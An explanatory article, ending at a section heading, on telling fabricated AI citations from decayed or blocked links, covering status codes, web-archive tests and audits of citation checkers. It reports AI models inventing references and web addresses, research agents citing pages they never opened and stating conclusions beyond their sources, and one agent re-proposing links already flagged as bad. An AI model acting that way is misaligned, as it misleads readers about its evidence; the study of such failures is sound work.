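# Telling fabricated references from decayed ones when auditing AI citations

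## Why a cited source may be impossible to find

AI systems that answer questions or write research reports usually support their claims with references, giving a web address or the author, title and year of a publication. Sometimes the reader follows a reference and gets an error page, or searches for the publication and can't find it. There are two standard explanations. It may be a *fabricated reference*, which means the AI model made up a work or web address that never existed (many papers call this a "hallucinated" or "phantom" reference). Or it may be a *decayed reference*, which means the source did exist at the cited address, but readers can no longer find it there or its text has since changed.

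Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that fabricated links call for tying what a model writes more closely to what it retrieves. Decayed links call for a fresher search index, or a check of every link before the answer is sent.

It can be hard to tell whether a dead link was fabricated or has decayed. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) studied about 1,000 reports by deep research agents, programs that search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. The team's software failed to fetch some of the cited pages, and the team sorted the failures by cause. One of its three examples of "Non-Existent or Fabricated URLs" is the root address of the domain that belongs to China's Ministry of Education, although both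 the ministry and the domain exist.

A likelier explanation is that the page existed but the software couldn't reach it. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) requested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025 through home internet connections in 14 countries. Of these sites, 91.3% loaded from Shanghai and 46.7% from the Netherlands. This doesn't establish why the ministry's address failed that day, and a misconfigured server is also possible, but it makes a failed request from abroad very poor evidence that the source was invented.

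### Four questions in one failed lookup

Audits often merge four questions that have separate answers:

- Did the cited work ever exist?
- Was this address ever the right one for it?
- Can a reader reach it there now?
- Does it support the claim that cites it?

The OPPO team labelled addresses that its software could not reach as if they had never existed. A model can cite a real paper but attach a link that never belonged to it. It can also give a correct address for a site it never opened. The ministry's domain, for example, follows the usual pattern for Chinese government sites, so a model could guess it.

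Audits also differ in what they count as "hallucinated". Rao and colleagues check web addresses and use the word for a dead address of which the main web archive has no copy, so a real article with a garbled link can be counted as hallucinated. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checks for the work itself by searching three scholarly databases for the title, authors and year that a model gave. The rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

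Even when a source can be found, a link checker can't show whether it supports the claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written reports with the documents those reports cited. For most of the seven systems tested, over half of the conclusions went materially further than the documents warranted, even though the documents were real.

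The terms for citation decay predate language models. *Link rot* occurs when a web address that once worked no longer leads to its page. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. *Content drift* occurs when the address still works but the page's content has changed since someone cited it. *Reference rot* covers both. A *dead link* is any web address that fails when a checker tries it, whether the address was invented, has rotted or is blocked.

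### How a reference gets into an answer

A language model writes by predicting the next word or word fragment from patterns in its training text. Without a search tool, it can only recall references, and it recalls famous works well and obscure ones poorly. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on computer science papers and found that accuracy rose with a paper's citation count. For papers with more than about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the bibliographic details almost word for word. The test required bare entries in a fixed format, so the model could not answer that it did not know, and it probably invented more references than it would in an ordinary conversation. Training can also encourage invention. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), the training objective favors plausible text over accurate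 text, and later tuning on human feedback can penalize "I don't know" and reward a confident, well-formed answer.

Faulty AI references are more often distorted recollections of real papers than pure inventions. Naser asked ten models for references in four academic fields and got 69,557. A matching program scored each one out of 100 for its resemblance to a database record, with the title counting for 60% and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser counted the 29,028 references that scored under 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3% of those scored between 65 and 79, and Naser considers them probably real papers with some details wrong. A web search confirmed 71 of 75 references sampled from that band as genuine. Another 31% of the 29,028 looked like corrupted versions of real titles, 4.7% were only loosely inspired by real work, and 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. Because the scores compare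 wording, some of the apparently corrupted titles may be inventions that happen to resemble real ones. Every model also did worse when the prompt asked for recent works than when it asked for foundational ones. This fits the explanation that models recall references imperfectly, since recent papers appear in few training documents or none.

Many of these half-remembered entries are *chimeric references*, which join parts of a real work, such as its subject or identifier, to invented authors, title or venue. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes real identifiers that point to unrelated work, and entries that combine fields from several genuine papers. Estimates of the share that is pure invention vary. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that Samar Ansari sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning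 conference, and classed 66% as total fabrications. Naser's figure is 6%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Naser counted everything the databases failed to match, including slightly wrong references to real papers, while Ansari counted only citations already identified as fabricated.

Most current research tools can search the web, and then a reference can come straight from a list of results. *OpenResearcher* (2026) sets out a typical design. A search returns a title, an address and a short excerpt for each hit, and opening the page is a separate step. Models often skip that step. Singha Roy and colleagues counted how many of its cited links each system had opened: between 16% and 30% for OpenAI's Sol 5.6, depending on the set of questions, and between 0.2% and 2.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. (Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Opus may have read more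 than its count of opened pages suggests.)

An address copied from search results usually existed when the search engine last visited it, but search indexes lag behind the web, so it may have died since. Copying therefore produces decayed references but hardly any fabricated ones, unless the model garbles the address. Some developers try to restrict their agents to copied addresses. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its agent not to guess or construct addresses for browsing. *Dr.Credit* (2026) instructs its agent to cite only pages it has successfully visited, each under an ID that the tool assigns. A model can disobey an instruction, but an ID that matches no visit is easy to catch.

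A model can also assemble a reference from patterns in its memory and its search results. Many sites build their addresses from a fixed pattern, such as the year, the month and the words of the headline. A model can follow that pattern to produce an address for a page that was never published. Rao and colleagues suspect that this happens when agents merge many retrieved pages into one report, but they could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm it.

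A model can also recall the address of a real page that no longer exists. Suppose its training text included a government page from 2016 that was removed in a later site redesign. The model may still reproduce the address exactly without searching, and the reference would still be decayed, not fabricated. This complicates an inference by Rao and colleagues, who treat a high share of once-real dead links as evidence that a system searched the web. Recall from training could produce the same pattern. A *retrieval log*, the record of which pages an AI system's search tool returned or opened while it wrote an answer, would usually show whether a link came from search or recall, but not every system supplies one. Singha Roy and colleagues note that Gemini Deep Research returns only the finished report and its links.

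### What a link checker sees

A link checker is a program that requests an address and records the reply. The one that Rao and colleagues used first requests only the page's header, then requests the full page if the server rejects the first request. The reply includes a three-digit status code, and IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry* is the official list of these codes. Codes that begin with 2 mean the request succeeded, and those that begin with 3 redirect the visitor to another address. Codes that begin with 4 indicate a problem with the request, and those that begin with 5 indicate a failure on the server.

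The most familiar error, 404 (Not Found), is among the least informative. Under RFC 9110, the standard that defines these codes, it means that the server found nothing at the address or will not disclose that something is there, and the absence may be temporary or permanent. 410 (Gone) is the preferred code when the server has grounds to treat the absence as permanent. The Queensland Government's guideline *HTTP status references* applies 404 to a page under review, a restricted page whose existence the site wants to hide, an address with no page, and an address where it is uncertain whether a page ever existed. It prescribes 410 for a page that the site has permanently removed. A 410 is therefore decent evidence that something once stood at the address, provided the site's administrators use the code properly. A 404 fits fabrication and decay equally well, and even the administrators may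 not know whether the page ever existed.

A 403 (Forbidden) or 429 (Too Many Requests) response means the server refused the checker's request. Rao and colleagues sampled 600 addresses that had returned neither success nor a 404, and reopened them in an automated browser that passes for ordinary Chrome. Of the 383 that had first returned a 403, 99.7% were not dead, and of the 110 that had returned a 429, 99.1% were not. Of those that had given connection errors, 47.7% were dead. However, in 83.8% of the 403 cases the browser met a paywall or robot filter on a working site and did not reach the page itself. A publisher's filter can look the same whether the cited article is real or invented. This matters most for scholarly sources, because academic publishers account for most of the 403s. Such refusals made up 17% of all the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited.

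Server errors, time-outs and failed domain lookups depend heavily on the checker's location. Time-outs accounted for 38% to 40% of Brussee's requests from outside mainland China, and Brussee attributes them mainly to network bottlenecks. Failed domain lookups were rarer, at 2.8% of requests, and every one that Brussee examined by hand was deliberate blocking of foreign visitors. Shaoyang city's websites returned a 502 (Bad Gateway) error to visitors abroad but loaded normally in China.

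Conversely, an address can return a success code even when the cited source isn't there. Some sites answer any unknown address with an error page but send the code 200 (OK), which is called a *soft 404*. Other sites redirect every unknown address to their home page. An invented address on either kind of site passes the check, as does a page whose content has changed since it was cited, or a lapsed domain that a new owner has filled with something else. A redirect can also be legitimate, when a site has moved a page and forwards visitors to the new address, so the auditor has to look at the destination to tell the difference.

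### Archives, identifiers and the table of causes

A *web archive* is a library of dated captures of web pages. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. An auditor who enters a dead address there sees any *archived copy* and its capture date. A copy can show what was once at the address, but the lack of one is weaker evidence because archives hold only part of the web.

A *persistent identifier* is a label that stays with a work when its web address changes. The most common one for scholarly articles is the DOI (digital object identifier), which a publisher registers and a lookup service converts into the article's current address. Leiden University's record for Brussee's article lists a DOI, the ordinary address on the publisher's site, and a second persistent identifier called a handle, which leads to the university's own record. If the publisher rearranged its site, the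 ordinary address could break, but the DOI would still work as long as the publisher updated its registration. A working DOI does not prove that a reference is genuine, because the DOI in a chimeric reference may belong to another article, in which case the checker lands on a working page about the wrong subject.

Sometimes a source can't be found because the checker misreads the citation. The OPPO team found that its software had mistaken whole bibliographic entries for web addresses. One error log shows that it tried to fetch the author names, title and journal details of an article about digital twins in water infrastructure. This request returned a 400 (Bad Request) error, as it would have whether or not the article exists. A stray bracket or full stop at the end of a link can also make a request fail.

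The table sets the main causes against their symptoms. A plain 404 is compatible with at least five of the eight.

| Cause | What the checker sees | What it can pass for |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 404 or a failed domain lookup; a success code on a site with soft 404s; no match in a catalogue | A deleted page |
| Chimeric reference | Often a live page or a working DOI that leads to a different work; a partial match in a catalogue | A sound reference, if nobody compares title and authors |
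| Typing error | 404 or a failed domain lookup, a character or two away from a working address | Invention |
| Moved page | A redirect to the new address, or a 404 if the site set up no redirect | A deleted page or an invention |
| Deleted page | 410 if the site marks its removals, otherwise 404 or a soft 404; a failed domain lookup if the whole site has gone | Invention |
| Changed page | A success code, with different text on the page | A sound reference, or a claim that the model made up |
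| Blocked checker | 403, 429, a time-out, a 502 or a failed domain lookup; the page may open in an ordinary browser or from another country | A deleted page or an invention |
| Faulty text extraction | 400 or 404 for a string that differs from the link in the text, or that was never a link | Invention |

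## The view that a dead link with no archived copy was probably invented

A 404 error doesn't show whether a page was deleted or never existed, so some auditors then check a web archive. In this *archive test*, they conclude that the reference has decayed if the archive holds a copy of the page, and that the model fabricated the reference if it doesn't.

The test assumes that real pages have usually been archived. Archives run software that follows links and copies the pages it finds, so it tends to eventually reach any page that other sites link to. It can't copy a page that never existed, so an auditor should expect the copy to be missing for nearly every fabricated address, but only for some of the decayed ones.

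A missing copy is stronger evidence of fabrication when *archive coverage* is higher, meaning that the archive holds copies of a larger share of the pages that really existed. Suppose coverage is 80%. A decayed address then has a 20% chance of having no copy, while a fabricated address has a chance close to 100%. The missing copy makes the odds of fabrication about five times higher, so an auditor who started at even odds would end at a probability of about 83%. If coverage is *c*, a missing copy multiplies the odds by about 1/(1 − *c*).

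The test takes only one or two requests to the site and one to the archive, with no human judgement or AI model, so an auditor can run it on hundreds of thousands of links. It also works on paywalled pages, where an auditor without a subscription can't compare the text with the claim.

Chatbots do invent the kind of addresses the test should catch. In 2024 Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked ChatGPT for links to well-known investigations and got false addresses for at least ten publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI. Its link to the Financial Times's reporting on the Wirecard fraud led to a 404 page. Its address for an Atlantic investigation had the right section, year and month, but the wrong article number and some wrong headline words. Asking again sometimes produced slight variations on the same false address, which would be hard to explain as decay.

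However, The Atlantic's site redirected that false address to another technology story from the same month, so a simple link checker could have recorded a working page. The archive test applies only to links that fail, so it misses inventions like this one. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often sites report success for pages that don't exist by requesting randomly named pages from 1,507 sites. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned the success code 200.

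### Medical links in SourceCheckup

Wu and colleagues used the archive this way in an April 2025 *Nature Communications* article. Their system, SourceCheckup, tests whether the sources that AI models cite for medical statements support those statements. According to Rao and colleagues, models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time, while models that retrieved pages from the web did not invent addresses. Wu and colleagues looked up the invalid links in the Wayback Machine, found copies of only a few, and concluded that the models had hallucinated the rest.

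It is reasonable to conclude that a dead link with no archived copy was probably invented if it came from a model without web access, which can only recall an address or make one up. Pew found that a quarter of pages from 2013 to 2023 have gone, so decay would not easily explain these models' failure rate of 30% to 60%. However, *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes SourceCheckup's finding that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval.

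### An audit of ten systems that search the web

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch applied the test to commercial systems with web search, where SourceCheckup had found no invented links. They count a link as dead if it returns an error code in the 400s or 500s or fails to connect. They call a dead link "stale" if the Wayback Machine holds a copy from any date, and otherwise "hallucinated":

fabricated links = dead links − dead links with an archived copy

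This audit therefore counts as fabricated every link it can't otherwise account for, including any real page that the checker marks as dead and that is missing from the archive.

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, along with reports that other researchers had already collected from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues report 53,090 links in DRBench, but the ten systems in their results account for only 23,269. They excluded the other 13 systems, mostly for lack of reliable data on whether the links worked. Three of those 13 had every link labelled fabricated, which Rao and colleagues took as a sign that the systems had done no real web retrieval. The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put these questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and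 collected 168,021 links.

The checking process had four steps:

1. Extract the links. For DRBench, the software searched the text of each report for anything that looked like a web address. For ExpertQA, it read the links from the data that each provider returned with the answer.
2. Request each address while posing as an ordinary browser, with up to 100 requests running at once.
3. Count error codes, failed connections and time-outs as dead. The exceptions were 403 responses and links to Reddit, which limits automated requests but loaded when the researchers tried individual links.
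4. Look up every dead link in the Wayback Machine.

The Reddit exception matters for one model, GPT-5.1. On ExpertQA, 18.2% of its links went to Reddit, and counting them all as dead would raise its rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

The table gives the DRBench results. The last column divides the share of links with an archived copy by the share that were dead.

| System | Links | Dead | Dead, no copy ("fabricated") | Dead, with copy ("decayed") | Share of dead links with a copy |
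|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 61% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
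| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% | 28% |

Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and the test labelled 3.0% to 13.3% fabricated. Rao and colleagues consider these rates lower bounds, although gaps in the archive inflate the share labelled fabricated.

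The last column is the best evidence for this view. All ten systems worked on the same 100 questions, and the same software checked their links against the same archive. If missing copies came only from gaps in the archive, the share of dead links with a copy should have been fairly similar across systems. But the share was about 65% for OpenAI's deep research agent and zero for four other OpenAI models with search. Rao and colleagues conclude that the four models invented every dead link they cited, while most of the agent's dead links had once been real.

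The zeros are unlikely to be luck, even though the samples are small. The four models' rates imply about 109 dead links in total. If each had even a 5% chance of being a decayed page with an archived copy, the chance of finding no copies would be under half a percent. But a fault in the lookup could also produce four zeros. For instance, if a search tool added a tracking tag to the end of every link, the archive might find no match for a page it had copied. The systems may also have cited different kinds of pages, some of which archives cover better than others.

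Rao and colleagues also compared the two deep research agents with the eight simpler search models. The test labelled 10.7% of the agents' links fabricated, against 4.8% for the simpler models. They suggest that errors may compound over many steps of retrieval and writing. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the average mostly reflects that agent. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than for six of the eight simpler models.

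The third step of the process probably inflated some of these figures. It counted time-outs as dead, and DRBench includes questions in Chinese. If a report correctly cited one of the Chinese government sites that time out for visitors from abroad, the process could label the link fabricated unless the Wayback Machine had a copy.

For ExpertQA, Rao and colleagues report only how many links were dead, not the archive results, so the range of 3% to 13% comes from DRBench. Overall, 8.2% of the ExpertQA links were dead (9.4% for Claude, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini). Rates by field ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Rao and colleagues suspect that medical sites often move or remove pages as clinical guidelines change.

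These figures probably include few invented links. The software took the ExpertQA links from the parts of each response that record web searches, such as Anthropic's block of search results, so most of the 8.2% probably comes from decay, blocking or an outdated index.

### The urlhealth tool and the links it can't classify

Rao and colleagues turned the test into a free tool called urlhealth, which is only 83 lines of Python code. PyPI's *urlhealth* page, in the public repository of Python packages, lists four verdicts:

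- LIVE: the address returns a 200.
- DEAD: it returns a 404, and the Wayback Machine has a copy. The tool also supplies the address of the copy.
- LIKELY_HALLUCINATED: it returns a 404, and the Wayback Machine has no copy.
- UNKNOWN: it returns any other code, or the connection fails.

This is more cautious than the process behind the table, because only a 404 leads to an archive lookup. Oddly, a 410 (Gone) therefore gets the verdict UNKNOWN even if the archive has a copy. An address on a domain that the model made up also gets UNKNOWN, because the connection fails before any server can return a 404.

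The UNKNOWN category held 5,898 of the 29,384 distinct ExpertQA addresses, or 20.1%. Rao and colleagues reopened 600 of these in a browser, 200 from each of the three models. Of the 600, 32.0% opened normally and 57.0% met a paywall, robot filter or rate limit on a working site, so 89.0% were not dead. The other 11.0% were dead. If that share held across the whole category, about 649 of the 5,898 addresses would be dead.

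The re-check supports the decision not to count 403s as dead, but it casts some doubt on the table of ten systems. That audit counted 429s and failed connections as dead, but when links were re-checked in a browser, nearly all of the 429s and about half of the failed connections were not dead. Some of the links labelled fabricated may therefore lead to live pages with no archived copy. The number is unknown because the browser sample came only from ExpertQA.

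### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues then gave urlhealth to the three ExpertQA models so they could test their links and replace the bad ones before finishing an answer. Claude and GPT-5.1 could call the tool while they searched and wrote. Gemini had to write its answer first and check the links in a separate turn, because Google's interface did not allow search and custom tools together. The experiment used 435 questions, about a fifth of the set.

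The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. These starting points differ from the rates in the main audit because Rao and colleagues recalculated them with the tool's own rules on the 435 questions. Their detailed results for GPT-5.1 suggest a smaller improvement. They list 0.6% of its links as dead with a copy and another 1.8% as likely fabricated, for a total of 2.4%, which would still be a large fall from 16.0%. The detailed percentages cover every link the model proposed, so they may include some that it later dropped.

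The tool helps only if the model acts on its verdicts. In a preliminary run with the smaller GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still not live. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses it had already flagged, and 48 likely fabricated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

The experiment is good evidence that checking links before sending an answer works, but it is not evidence that the archive test classifies links correctly, because a model can remove a dead link without determining whether it was fabricated or decayed. Rao and colleagues also did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model that only has to produce working links could pass the tool's check with a loosely related page.

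### Why the cause matters for the repair

Even if the same check catches both kinds of dead link, telling them apart matters for fixing the systems that produce them, which Rao and colleagues also want developers to do. Each kind needs a different repair, because a fresher search index can't stop a model from making up addresses, and tying a model to its search results doesn't help when those results are out of date.

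If the table's labels are right and developers stopped all fabrication, the four OpenAI search models would have no dead links, and the rate for Gemini's deep research agent would fall from 18.5% to 5.2%. The rate for OpenAI's agent would fall only from 10.1% to 6.6%, because most of its dead links were once real. Distinguishing decayed links from fabricated ones also helps with a single reference, since an editor can replace a decayed link with its archived copy.

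Rao and colleagues suggest allowing models to cite only pages they have visited. That would remove most of current systems' citations. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 opened between 1.1% and 3.5% of the links it cited, depending on the set of questions, and that a system called Luna opened between 9% and 19%. In one set, 45 of Luna's 65 reports cited no page that it had opened. Letting models cite any address their search tool had returned should prevent invented addresses just as well, but models could still cite pages they had never read.

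### Models released in 2026

All the systems that Rao and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models seem to produce fewer dead links. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on research questions from DRBench and from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search problems. They ran each model inside a research agent they had built. They counted a link as working only if their software could retrieve content from the page, so paywalls, bot filters and time-outs counted as failures.

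Of the models released in 2026, GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks. The share of working links was 99.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some open models did much worse. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, had 80.8% working links and produced a report with valid citations for only 30% of the questions.

Onweller and colleagues did not use the archive test, so they can't say which failures were fabricated. But any fabricated link that returned an error counted as a failure, so the number of failures limits how many such links there could have been. GPT-5.4 can have cited very few, if any. An invented address could still have passed if it returned a 200, and so could a block page. Zhang's automated labels suggest that about a fifth of pages that return a 200 to a simple program lack the main content.

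Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls two of the models could use for searching, from 2 to 150. The share of working links did not steadily decline for either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. This counts against the idea that longer research necessarily leads to more invented links, at least for these models.

The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure because the two studies used different agents and different definitions of failure. But in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) did run the archive test on three models from 2026, and they labelled only 0.1% to 1.8% of the citations drawn from search results as fabricated.

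A missing archived copy is less conclusive when fabrication is rarer. With the illustrative archive coverage of 80%, a missing copy raises the probability of fabrication from 50% to 83% if fabricated and decayed links are equally common. If only one dead link is fabricated for every ten that have decayed, a missing copy raises the probability to just 33%, so decay is still more likely. The view is therefore strongest for models that write addresses from memory, like the ones without web access in SourceCheckup.

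Models still often invent references when they give publication details instead of links. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counted a reference as fabricated if a bibliographic search could not find its title. By that measure, 35.3% of the responses from the five models first released in 2026 were fabricated, compared with 55.4% across all 26 models.

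## The view that a failed search does not show invention

The biomedical study and the archive test both treat a failed search as a sign of fabrication. The objection is that a search can also fail because the software misread the reference or the database doesn't cover the source. On this view, an auditor should presume that a cited source exists until there is positive evidence that it doesn't.

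Positive evidence means a detail in the reference that turns out to be false. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) classed a reference in a computing education paper as fabricated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record for it and it also contained false details. For example, one reference gave pages 974 to 980 of a 2023 conference volume, but no paper in that volume starts on page 974, and the reference's title belonged to a real paper by entirely different authors.

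The main argument for this caution is that fabricated references are rare in much of what auditors check, which makes a failed search weaker evidence of fabrication, just as it does a missing archived copy. Suppose a search fails for 90% of fabricated references and 5% of real ones. If a chatbot invents one in three of its references, a reference that fails the search has a 90% chance of being fabricated. If only one reference in 700 is fabricated, the chance is about 2.5%.

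### An audit that found 17%, then 0.14%

In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) audited 50 surveys of research on large language models and generative AI, posted to the preprint server arXiv between September 2024 and January 2026. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported that 939 of the surveys' 5,514 references (17.0%) were "phantoms" that led to no digital object. İlter suggested that AI writing tools find the right titles but make up the identifiers. İlter eventually found a far lower rate, near one in 700.

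İlter then revised the paper and found no fabricated references among the 939. In the revision, İlter counted 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references. That rate is 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%), and the original rate was almost 120 times as high.

The first version's software worked in five steps:

1. Search the text of each reference for a DOI or an arXiv number, using patterns that describe what these identifiers look like.
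2. Look up any identifier it found. If the lookup returned the success code 200, count the reference as valid.
3. Set aside any text in which spaces made up less than 10% of the characters. Ordinary English has about 15% to 18%, so a lower share suggests that the software ran words together when it extracted them from the PDF. These references counted as "unknown".
4. Search for the remaining references by title in Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Score the best match out of 100.
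5. Count a score of 85 or more as valid, 50 to 85 as "sloppy" and anything lower as a phantom.

This process labelled 2,259 references valid, 536 sloppy, 1,780 unknown and 939 phantoms. The score in step 4 depends on the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − number of edits / length of the longer text)

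This formula heavily penalizes extra text, and the first version doesn't describe a step that separates a title from the authors and venue around it. For example, the reference "A. Vaswani et al. Attention is all you need. In NeurIPS, 2017." has 62 characters, of which the title takes up 25. Even if the database returns the right paper, turning the reference into the title means deleting 37 characters. The score therefore can't exceed about 40, and a correct reference to one of the best-known papers in AI would count as a phantom.

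The reported scores fit this kind of failure. Of the 939 phantoms, 737 scored between 25 and 50, with an average of 36.8. İlter called them "syntax errors" and, in the first version, described them as real papers whose text the PDF extraction had corrupted. By that account, more than three quarters of the phantoms were real. Leaving them out would have cut the rate from 17.0% to 3.7%.

Another 154 phantoms were "broken links", meaning their DOIs returned a 404. The software had evidently cut some of these DOIs short. Twenty-nine stopped after "10.48550/ar", although arXiv's DOIs continue with "Xiv" and the paper's number. Four more stopped partway through the standard form for computational linguistics papers. The first version lists these 33 under "hallucinated" DOI prefixes, though the same table gives truncation or incompleteness as the likely cause. It also says the broken links had valid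 titles, but their average title score was exactly zero. Even unrelated titles usually share some letters, so the title search probably returned nothing for these references or never ran.

The last 48 phantoms scored below 25. A score that low means only that the best search result looked very different from the extracted text, though İlter originally considered these phantoms pure hallucinations.

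Two other results could have raised suspicion. The phantom rate ranged from 0% to 58.8% between papers but barely changed over the 16 months. İlter attributed the differences between papers to authors' habits and their use of AI, and thought the rate stayed flat because fast AI-assisted writing had reached a balance with reviewers' limited capacity to check. A software fault explains both results more simply, because some PDF layouts are harder for software to read than others, and they don't get harder from month to month.

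Running the same software on papers from before ChatGPT would have been a good test, since any phantom citations in them would have had another cause. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) includes such a baseline, comparing the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. It separates real papers cited under a rephrased title from citations with no trace of a matching work, and reports 38 of the second kind in 13 of 353 papers.

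### The adjustment to 26.7%

İlter's first version also argued that 17.0% was probably too low, because some of the unknown references might be phantoms as well. It assumed that 70% of them were valid and counted the other 30% as phantoms:

17.0% + 0.3 × 32.3% = 26.7%

This step counted the equivalent of 534 references as phantoms without evidence against any of them. The first version calls it an application of Bayes' theorem, but the calculation only restates the assumed 70%. The software put references in the unknown group because it couldn't read their text properly, and İlter notes that many legitimate references in AI papers point to code repositories, technical reports and blogs that the databases don't index. Neither is a reason to suspect invention. At the revised rate of 0.14%, the 1,780 unknown references would include two or three fabrications.

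The adjustment also corrected for errors in only one direction, since it allowed for fabrications among the unknowns but left the 737 misread references in the 17.0%. İlter then used the 17.0% in a model in which papers inherit references from earlier papers at random and nobody corrects them. In that model, the share of verifiable citations halves after about 3.7 generations of papers. With a rate of 0.14%, the same formula gives about 480 generations.

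### How other checkers treat real references

Many other tools also flag large numbers of real references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 real ones and 33 with problems, such as a wrong DOI, mismatched authors or no trace of the work.

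| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The sample is small, and 65 of the references come from one document, so a single awkward PDF could have changed the percentages a lot. Still, every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references.

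General-purpose AI models also mistake genuine references for fake ones. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 flagged 1,379 of the genuine references as fake (48%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 756 (26%) and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 412 (14%). GPTZero, a commercial detection service, flagged 1,358 (47%). CiteAudit's own system, which searches the web and then scholarly sources before classifying a reference, flagged 149 (5%) and caught 444 of the 467 faulty references.

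These rates vary between test sets. On a second set, where Shi and colleagues made the faulty references by altering real ones, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of them. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, but for these two models they clearly aren't. The figures for CiteAudit's own system have also changed since the first version of the paper. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, which covered that version, reported that the system caught all 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 100 genuine ones.

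The false flags may occur partly because models don't look anything up. Shi and colleagues found in follow-up tests that the commercial models did not reliably search even when told to. A model that relies on memory can easily mistake an unfamiliar paper for an invented one. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found this pattern with recent papers in *HALLMARK*, a test set of 2,526 references for comparing checkers. Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main set, which covers mostly 2021 to 2023, and 76% of real references from 2024 and 2025.

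Giving a model access to databases can make it wrongly flag more real references. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of false flags was about 3.4 times as high when it could call a reference-checking program as when it could not. Kim and colleagues explain that models with lookup tools tend to flag a reference as soon as one database has no match. Each database covers only part of the literature, so real papers are routinely missing from one of them.

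Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from several databases or a record contradicts it, and sending the rest to a person. They built a two-stage checker along these lines. The first stage compares references with databases by fixed rules, and the second uses a language model with lookup tools to examine only those still unsettled. The best version caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They consider this an upper bound on performance because they developed the first stage alongside the test.

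### Where the false flags come from

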